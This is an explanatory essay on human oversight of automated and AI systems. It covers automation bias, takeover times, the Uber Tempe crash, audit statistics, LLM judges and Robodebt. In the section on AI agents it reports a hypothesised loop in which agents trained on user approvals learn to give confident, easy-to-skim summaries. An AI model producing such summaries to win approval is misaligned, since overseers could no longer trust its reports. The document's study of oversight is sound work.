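Another remedy is to show people the best case for each side. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions with two possible answers. They told participants that the model, an early version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

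Arguments for both sides produced no overall gain even with a model that was wrong on about a quarter of the questions. If they also lead people to reject some right answers, they would do more damage with a system that is wrong 2% of the time, because there are more right answers to reject. The method therefore makes most sense for cases that someone already has reason to doubt.

Letting people do their own research didn't reliably help. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants could check the model's long answers online. Afterwards they were more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones, possibly because people who search for support for a claim often find some.

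A warning about particular cases has done better in a trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one on 72 doctors with AI training, who each diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT available. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light with a rating supplied by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

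This is good evidence that a warning can direct a doctor's attention to the right cases. The success may be due as much to the three extra models as to the doctors, because the light worked as a second opinion. The warning might also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, since models trained on similar material could all make the same mistake and produce a green light.

Planting known errors in the output makes reviewers see errors more often. Airports do something similar when they add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tell the screener about them. Wolfe and colleagues tested a related idea in 2007 and found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses in the searches that followed. But people also raised more false alarms, so a reviewer trained this way could still fail the reviewer condition if the system is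 very accurate.

Planting errors also lets the clinic measure the pharmacist's catch rate. Suppose it adds 300 fictitious wrong decisions a month, spread through the queue, and makes sure that none can reach a patient. Wrong decisions then rise from 2% to almost 5% of those she sees, and reviewing the extra ones takes her 15 hours. If she catches 180 of the planted errors, her catch rate is about 60%, give or take 6 points. A second pharmacist can estimate her false override rate by examining the real decisions she changed and counting how many were right before. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones as closely as possible. If the clinic plants obvious overdoses while the system's actual mistakes involve subtle drug interactions, the measured catch rate will be much higher than her catch rate for real errors.

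## Can a supervisor step in in time?

A supervisor has to find a problem and act before it causes harm, because the system keeps running while she works out what is wrong. A reviewer who must approve each output doesn't have this deadline.

### What automation leaves people to do

The classic account of this difficulty, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), describes how engineers automate whatever they can in an industrial plant and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the controls and taking over when something fails. Handling a failure takes more skill than ordinary running, because the usual actions may not work. But the operator gets less practice, since the machine does the ordinary running.

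Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then swings above and below the target. Someone who has spent years only watching may control the plant no better than a beginner, and won't know whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

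The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Lisanne Bainbridge saw another problem with asking a person to check a machine's decisions. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

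### Attention over a long watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied attention in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice as far, which happened about two dozen times an hour. They missed about one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that.

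Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work when she called it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults. That is too strong, since his volunteers still caught most of the jumps. But a real supervisor may wait weeks for a fault, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how people take over when automation fails. People made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The help ranged from none to full automation. When the system failed, people who had been relying on full automation took longer to decide alone than those who had been working by hand. They had noticed the basic facts about as well, but understood less well what those facts meant. The problem was smaller when people had kept some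 control. Endsley and Kiris thought the likely cause was the change from making decisions to watching the system make them.

Keeping people involved can conflict with getting the best results in normal operation. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate targets moving towards the centre of a screen, with the computer doing different parts of the work. At three random moments in some trials, the computer handed all the work back to the students for one minute. Students handled the most targets when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. But according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people also found it harder to recover from automation failures when they were no longer carrying out the strategy themselves. *From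 Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the general pattern an "automation conundrum", in which operators become less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more reliable.

### Counting the seconds

An intervention has four steps. The supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Supervision can prevent the harm only if

notice + understand + decide + act < T

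where T is the time until the last moment at which acting still works. That moment comes before the harm itself, sometimes well before.

Suppose a self-driving car is going 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second, and its software fails to detect a lorry stopped 80 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², stops the car in about 29 metres. The person in the driver's seat must therefore start braking within the first 51 metres, so T is about 2.5 seconds. The step times below are illustrative.

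| Step | Watching the road | Looking away at first |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the lorry | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Understand that the car won't brake | 0.4 s | 0.8 s |
| Decide to brake rather than swerve | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Move a foot to the pedal | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Result | Stops 21 metres short | Hits the lorry at about 37 mph |

The second step is harder for a supervisor than for an ordinary driver, who knows that the car won't brake by itself. A supervisor has to judge whether the car is about to handle the problem, and waiting to find out uses up the time left to step in.

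*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control at 70 mph when the car prompted them and there was no emergency. The times ranged from 1.9 seconds to 25.7 seconds, long enough for a car at that speed to travel half a mile. Drivers would presumably react faster if they saw danger, but a designer who relies on them should plan for slow drivers, since an average gives little information about how many will be too late.

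### The Tempe crash

Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe shows how little time a monitor may get. The official accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), comes from America's National Transportation Safety Board. Together with Smart Cities Dive, which gives the time at which the software recognised the emergency, it allows a reconstruction of the final seconds:

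- **5.6 seconds before impact:** the car, travelling at 45 mph, detected Elaine Herzberg. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
- **1.2 seconds:** the software recognised that a collision was imminent.
- **About 1 second:** the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked back at the road.
- **0.2 seconds:** the car sounded a warning.
- **0.02 seconds:** Vasquez began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

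Uber had designed the system to leave hard emergency braking to the driver, and had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Vasquez was therefore the last protection against the failures that the software couldn't recognise. The warning was useless to her, because nobody can understand a hazard and brake in a fifth of a second. By the time the software recognised the emergency, the car was only about 24 metres away, less than the 29 metres it needed to stop in the example above.

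The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The car had been in autonomous mode for 19 minutes and was on its second loop of an established test route. The NTSB also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one, which removed the colleague who might have told Vasquez to put her phone away.

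The crash is weak evidence about people who are trying to concentrate, because Vasquez had placed the phone by the console at the start of the trip. It is better evidence about Uber, which had no effective way to make sure she was watching.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. Uber also made Volvo's safety systems available while its own software was driving. Both changes reduced the need for a person to react within seconds.

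### Colonoscopies without the AI

A supervisor who reacts in time can still fail if she has lost the skill to do the job herself. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

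Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. For example, doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The patients also differed between the periods. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but they had no similar centres without AI to compare with.

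Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have grown used to the highlights and searched less actively without them, rather than lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over thousands of procedures, so this explanation seems at least as likely. If it's correct, the doctors may need only a reminder that the AI is off, rather than practice to restore a lost skill. Either way, a hospital shouldn't assume that when the system fails, its doctors will find as much as they did before they had it.

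### Why airliners still have two pilots at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as flying with two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a large survey, interviews and two simulator experiments.

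EASA's guidance lets a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. The proposal would leave the other pilot alone for two to two and a half hours. Earlier research suggests grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and a pilot dealing with a serious failure may not be able to wait that long for help. In the simulator, crews found it hard to work as a team again after an emergency woke the second pilot, partly because that pilot had missed so much of the flight. Most participants in the other experiment also had trouble keeping to the recovery period, which several called unrealistic.

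Some of the evidence was more favourable. The simulator experiment on sleep found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance, though it had few participants. Manufacturers also hadn't given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot.

The research concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", a finding welcomed by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend flying large airliners with one pilot. One pilot with a better cockpit might still prove just as safe, but aviation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the second person. Uber, by contrast, removed the second person from its test cars while the software was still in development.

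### AI agents and the people who watch them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent wants her own task finished but also has to supervise the agent doing it. She can't read everything the agent produces, so she takes shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. The user also gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge.

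They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user who approves anything fluent will reward the agent for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make the next careless approval more likely. Developers could cause this unintentionally by treating approval as a sign of success.

This position paper reports no new experiments. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence on fading skills comes from users' own accounts or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't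 learn to supervise agents well.

They also say somebody must assess an agent's actions as it runs, because neither testing beforehand nor checking the output will catch every mistake. But they say people often can't keep up with a running agent. If both are true, a better screen will only partly solve the problem, and tight limits on what the agent may do without permission look more dependable. Mitchell and colleagues include such limits among their remedies.

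Faas and colleagues tested how much a better screen can do. Two months into their study of the eight statistics tutors, they changed the interface and updated the AI learning assistant. Tutors could now:

- filter conversations by features such as length;
- save conversations for later;
- read comments on their own feedback;
- share conversations with one another;
- send messages to students.

The update to the assistant, based on the tutors' earlier comments, told it to keep explanations short and give less away in its hints.

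Tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight rated their mastery of the task higher than before. But they still found the work repetitive and doubted that it made a difference. They also gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, and no interface could fix that problem.

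The study covered eight tutors and only about three weeks on the new interface, so it is weak evidence about supervisors in general. It also didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught, and the filter might have reduced that number. If tutors read only the conversations they find interesting, they may miss faults in the dull ones, so an organisation that offers a filter should also assign some conversations at random.

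### What helps

People are bad at watching for rare events, so an alarm should alert them. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for this purpose, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses the operator. The alarm should also sound while the system can still compensate for the problem. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the crew didn't notice the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The plane then fell thousands of feet before they regained control. An alarm that reported how much the autopilot was compensating could have given them more time.

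Someone also has to check that the alarm works. In 1987 an airliner crashed on take-off in Detroit, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew hadn't set the wing flaps for take-off, and the system that should have warned them had failed.

Supervisors need regular practice without the system. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that is impractical. She added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least real experience. The prescription clinic could have its pharmacist decide 20 requests a day without seeing the system's answers. At three minutes each, this would take an hour, and comparing her answers with the system's would show whether she was getting worse.

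Giving the supervisor a smaller, permanent share of the work may also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots who kept the final decision to release a weapon responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots whose computer handled all the targeting.

Rotating supervisors limits fatigue, and Mackworth's results suggest changing the person on watch about every half hour. But a new supervisor needs time to learn what is going on. If each one arrives 15 minutes early, every half-hour watch takes 45 minutes of staff time. The extra staff time makes sense for a control room where a missed alarm could kill someone, but probably not for a help desk.

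Mitchell and colleagues propose giving a break or retraining to supervisors who miss planted errors. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep supervisors alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling supervisors that it plants errors and revealing each one soon afterwards, so that they don't blame the system for it.

The supervisor may be away, so the system needs a safe default for when nobody responds. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. The default is easier for a coding agent, which can usually wait before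 deleting anything. The clinic could likewise hold any prescription that its alarm flags until the pharmacist has looked at it. By the causal test, she would then be in the loop for those prescriptions, and she would no longer have a deadline, though a patient might have to wait for a drug.

### When supervision is only nominal

Supervision is nominal if the supervisor couldn't prevent the harm even by doing the job as well as people can. She may lack the authority to stop the system, never receive the information that shows she should, or have both and still be too late. An organisation can test for this by safely staging faults at unannounced times and measuring how often supervisors finish all four steps before the deadline.

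Suppose the clinic sends prescriptions out at once, and patients take their drugs two hours later. An alarm flags the dangerous prescriptions, but the pharmacist checks the alarms only every four hours, and then needs ten minutes to review a case and reach the patient. She is in time only if the alarm sounded no more than an hour and fifty minutes before she looked. If alarms are equally likely at any moment, that happens 46% of the time. The other 54% of dangerous prescriptions are effectively unsupervised, however careful she is. To be in time for all of them, she would have to check the alarms at least every hour and fifty minutes.

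## Can quality be shown without checking every output?

An audit sample can show roughly how often a system is wrong, but only if the sample is random. If the clinic's pharmacist audits only the decisions that patients complained about, she learns little about the others. If each of the month's 10,000 decisions is equally likely to be chosen, she can calculate how far the sample's error rate is likely to be from the true one. Precision depends mainly on how many decisions she checks, so 300 checks are almost as informative about a million decisions as about 10,000.

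### The rule of three

Suppose the pharmacist checks n decisions and finds no errors. The system's true error rate, p, may still be above zero. If errors are independent, the chance that all n decisions are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

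p ≈ 3/n

Checking 300 decisions and finding no errors supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and checking 3,000 supports a claim of below 0.1%. *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, set out the rule behind these figures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* argues that every practising surgeon should know it, since a run of 30 operations without complications only rules out complication rates above about 10%.

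The bound is too cautious to serve as a best estimate of the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it to calculate costs can backfire, and recommend combining the sample with what is already known. Suppose similar systems made one error in 200 decisions, and the clinic gives that record the weight of 200 checks. After 300 clean checks, the clinic's best estimate is one error in 500, or 0.2%. If an error costs $5,000, the expected cost is $10 a decision, whereas the 1% bound would give $50. The $10 estimate depends on how similar the earlier systems are to this one.

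Even one or two errors loosen the bound considerably.

| Errors found | Upper bound from 300 checks | Checks needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 630 |
| 5 | 3.5% | about 1,050 |

The pharmacist has to choose the sample size before she starts. If she keeps adding checks after each error until the bound looks good enough, a bad system gets several chances to pass.

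### Showing that the system is no worse than the staff

The clinic's staff get 3% of requests wrong, and its non-inferiority margin is half a percentage point, so the system must be shown to get fewer than 3.5% wrong. The sample size depends on d, the gap between the system's true error rate and that limit. For a 95% bound and an 80% chance that a good enough system passes, the clinic needs about

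n = 6.2 × p(1 − p)/d²

If the system gets 2% wrong, the gap is 1.5 points and about 540 checks are enough. If it gets 3% wrong, the same as the staff, the gap is only half a point and the clinic needs about 7,200 checks. In that second case, halving the margin would quadruple the number of checks. These figures assume the staff's 3% error rate is known. If the clinic has to estimate that rate too, from an equally large sample, the 7,200 checks become 14,400 for the system and 14,400 for the staff.

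It is therefore almost impossible to prove that a system meets its standard if it only just does. If the limit for minor errors is 200 a month and the system makes 195, showing that it complies would take about 473,000 checks, or nearly four years of the clinic's decisions.

### Looking where the serious errors are

Suppose 10 of a month's 10,000 decisions could do serious harm, and 8 of those 10 are among the 500 requests for high-risk drugs, such as blood thinners. A random sample of 300 from all the decisions has a 26% chance of including at least one of the 10. A random sample of 300 from the high-risk requests has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one.

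To estimate the overall rate from such a sample, the clinic must weight each group by its share of requests. Here serious errors affect 1.6% of the high-risk requests, which are 5% of the total, and about 0.02% of the rest, which gives 0.1% overall. Pooling the two groups' results without weights would make the system look much worse than it is. Concentrating checks on one group also leaves a looser bound on the error rate in the others, so the clinic should still draw some checks from all requests.

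### An audit plan for the clinic

The clinic's standard allows 200 minor errors a month, 20 errors that could make someone ill and 1 that could put someone in hospital. The clinic is considering a new system that it hopes will make about 100 minor errors and 5 that could make someone ill.

The limit for errors that could make someone ill is 0.2%, so 1,500 checks that find none would be enough. But a system that makes 5 such errors a month has only a 47% chance of passing that test. The clinic would do better to plan for 3,150 checks and allow up to two such errors, which gives the same system a 79% chance of passing. At three minutes each, the checks take about 158 hours. The same sample is large enough for minor errors, which have a limit of 2%. If a system makes 100 of these a month, the checks would find about 32, which puts the upper bound on its minor error rate at about 1.3%.

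The limit on errors that could put someone in hospital is one in 10,000. Showing that the system meets this limit would take 30,000 checks that find no such error, which means checking every decision for three months. The clinic therefore has to prevent these errors in another way, such as using separate software to block dangerous prescriptions or requiring a pharmacist to approve the drugs concerned.

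After launch, the pharmacist checks 600 decisions a month, which takes 30 hours. Half come at random from all requests and half from the 500 high-risk ones. In the random half she should find about 3 errors, and the clinic investigates if she finds 7 or more. If the error rate hasn't changed, this threshold causes a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate triples, she has a 79% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month.

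### Errors with a shared cause

A random sample of last month's decisions supports a claim about last month even if all the errors had one cause, because the randomness comes from how the decisions were selected. The claim extends to next month only if errors keep occurring independently and at the same rate. Software errors often aren't independent, because one fault can affect every copy whenever a particular situation comes up.

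NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a fault of this kind. Waymo's driverless taxis would stop for a school bus, then move off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 incidents that school year. Because the cars shared their software, a fault in one was stronger evidence about the others than one human driver's habit of passing buses would be about other drivers.

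The sample's variety therefore matters as well as its size. Suppose the clinic's 3,000 clean decisions covered only 30 drugs, and the system tends to get a drug's rules either entirely right or entirely wrong. The clinic then has 30 successes, rather than 3,000, from which to predict how the system will handle a new drug. Even if the new drug resembles the old ones, the upper bound on the chance of an error is about 10%.

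### Wrong reference answers

The auditor makes mistakes too. If the system's true error rate is e, and she has a catch rate c and a false override rate f, the error rate she reports will be about

e·c + (1 − e)·f

With the earlier figures of 60% and 1%, a system that gets 0.5% of its outputs wrong appears to get 1.3% wrong, and a perfect system appears to get 1% wrong. She therefore couldn't show an error rate below 1%, however many outputs she checked.

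A second pharmacist can fix much of this by examining every alleged error, which takes little time because there are few of them. This removes the false alarms but not the errors the first pharmacist missed. If the first pharmacist catches only 60% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 supports an error rate below 1.7% rather than below 1%. As in ordinary review, planted errors can be used to measure her catch rate, and she should decide each case before seeing the system's answer.

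### New cases, new versions and drift

Test cases can be easier than real ones, as the German diabetes centre found when its system rejected a quarter of patients' photographs. The remedy is to sample the real requests the system receives, including those it fails to process.

An updated model is a new system, so the old version's record is only indirect evidence of its quality. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated its software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after the update.

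The clinic can test an update by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past requests and checking only the decisions that differ. Each request ends in a prescription or a refusal, so where the versions agree, both are right or both are wrong. If they differ on 150 requests, checking those takes seven and a half hours and shows how many errors the update added or removed. The test can't show how the new version handles requests unlike those 10,000.

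Results also go out of date even when the system doesn't change. The clinic can watch for drift by tracking the share of refusals and the mix of drugs, which needs no reference answers. But a new medical guideline can make a previously correct decision wrong without changing either measure, so the clinic also needs fresh audits. At 300 random checks a month, a full year provides 3,600, which gives a fairly tight bound but averages old conditions with new ones. Using only the latest month reflects current conditions but gives a looser bound.

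### Using one AI model to grade another

An AI model could grade all 10,000 decisions for much less money than a pharmacist. Researchers call such a grader an LLM (large language model) judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that a judge's preferences can depend on an answer's position, its length, or whether a model from the judge's own family wrote it. If a clinic used closely related models to make and grade the decisions, the grader could give good marks to mistakes that both models make.

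The judge's instructions can also distort its marks. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed the balance of accepted and rejected examples shown to the judge. When most of the examples were accepted, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, the judge stayed close to human consensus. The bias therefore only inflated measured accuracy, although the experiment covered a single pair of models. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make the judge reliable on individual answers.

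Researchers often show that an LLM judge mostly agrees with people, then treat its scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that this produces too many false findings. On many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The remaining disagreements can all favour one side, and grading more outputs then makes the biased figure look more precise without making it more accurate. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a difference that looked highly significant but was entirely false.

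A small human-checked sample can correct the judge. The method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the judge's average mistake from its overall result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which for error rates is

estimated error rate = judge's rate on all outputs − average of (judge's mark − human's mark) on the checked sample

where a mark is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right". If the checked sample is random and the human marks are correct, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is.

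Suppose the judge marks 2.2% of 10,000 decisions as wrong. The pharmacist checks another 500 at random and finds 10 wrong, while the judge marks 11 of the same 500 as wrong. They disagree on three decisions: the judge raised two false alarms and missed one error. The judge therefore overcounts by one in 500, or 0.2 percentage points, and subtracting this from 2.2% gives a corrected estimate of 2.0%, give or take 0.7 points. The pharmacist's 500 checks alone would also have given 2.0%, but give or take 1.2 points. She would need about 1,400 checks to get the same precision without the judge, so using the judge saves her about 900 checks, or nearly 45 hours.

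If they had disagreed on nine decisions instead, this simple version would have gained almost nothing. The judge can help much only if it makes mistakes less often than the system does, which becomes harder as the system improves. Arawjo uses a refined version that gives a noisy judge less weight, and recommends against using a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is below 0.2. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. The clinic would need far more, because 15 checks of a system that gets 2% wrong would usually include no errors.

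### What driverless cars have shown

Fatal crashes are so rare that test driving can hardly measure how often they happen. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, used the rule of three to calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers, given the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To have an 80% chance of showing that driverless cars were 20% safer, the same fleet would have to travel 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. The human rate could also change in the meantime, as it had already fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

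Google's fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had about 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82% lower.

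These figures are strong evidence that the cars cause less serious harm than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. They don't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. They also don't cover driving in snow, and they combine results from many software versions.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. RAND's 275 million miles would be enough only if the fleet had no deaths, and would show only that its death rate was no worse than the 2013 rate.

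An independent study supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, covered 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes than with human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The comparison depended heavily on what counted as a crash, because only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes that companies had reported with the automation engaged were serious enough to be included under that definition. The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their mileage, and it considers federal data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion.

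A low crash rate also doesn't rule out specific faults, because even hundreds of millions of good miles are little evidence about situations that rarely came up in them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one empty car drove onto a flooded road in April. Two months after that recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described cars that might drive at speed into motorway construction zones.

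A serious crash by a driverless car draws attention, so every mile gets a basic check with little extra work. But at the clinic, a wrongly renewed prescription may go unnoticed until a pharmacist looks for it.

### A meta-analysis that AI agents carried out

The automated meta-analysis of people working with AI had very little human checking. AI agents screened 15,495 records, passed 2,403 to full-text review, kept 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effects from them. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work while building the system. After the first full search, they reviewed 30 papers at each of the screening, full-text review and extraction steps. They call this a "sanity check" and don't report how many mistakes they found.

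They also had a model from a different family audit 30 papers at each step. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The disagreements at full-text review arose because the auditing model couldn't access the papers, so the 83% figure reflects that limitation more than the agents' accuracy.

Finding no errors in 30 papers rules out only an error rate above about 10%, by the rule of three, so up to about 40 of the 420 papers could still contain a wrong number. This bound assumes that the auditing model catches every error, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models may make the same errors. A few random errors would hardly change an average over 1,955 effects, but a shared misreading could matter much more. For example, if an agent mistook standard errors for standard deviations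 in experiments with 25 people per group, those effects would look five times as large.

Studies the agents wrongly rejected are harder to find. If 1% of the 13,092 records rejected at screening were eligible, the analysis would be missing about 131 studies, but a random check of 30 rejections would miss all of them 74% of the time. A check of 300 would find at least one about 95% of the time, and abstracts are quick to read. The audit also covers only the October 2026 results, while the system keeps adding papers. Vaccaro and colleagues say larger independent audits are necessary and plan to expand their own.

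### Which error rates an audit can show

The clinic's costs show where auditing stops being practical.

| Claim | Clean checks needed | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 15 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| Below 0.001% | 300,000 | 15,000 hours |

The clinic has the capacity to do the first check every month and the second for each new version of the system. The third would require checking every decision for three months. The fourth would require checking every decision for two and a half years, and by then the system or the clinic's patients would probably have changed.

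Clinics that run the same version could pool their audits. If 100 of them each audited 300 decisions in a month, they would have 30,000 in total, although they would have to agree on what counts as an error. Where checking is reliable and takes little effort, every output can be checked, as when a computer verifies every step of a proof.

Checking more outputs doesn't help when the danger is a situation that has not yet come up, because no sample of past outputs contains it. It also can't establish an error rate for decisions with no agreed right answer, such as whether to grant asylum.

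## How systems with no human check have failed

An audit finds errors only if someone does it and compares the outputs with correct answers. Australia's welfare department and Michigan's unemployment agency did neither until their automated systems had wrongly demanded money from many thousands of people. Both cases are well documented because they became scandals, so they are a poor guide to how often unchecked systems fail. They are more useful for understanding how such failures happen and what might have stopped them.

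### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. The system compared the income people declared each fortnight with the income their employers reported to the tax office. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer gave, which was often the whole year. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid.

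Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She correctly reports that she now earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
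| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None | A$50 |

The system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty raises the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule is wrong because Australian law bases the benefit on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the commission, explained in The Conversation that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

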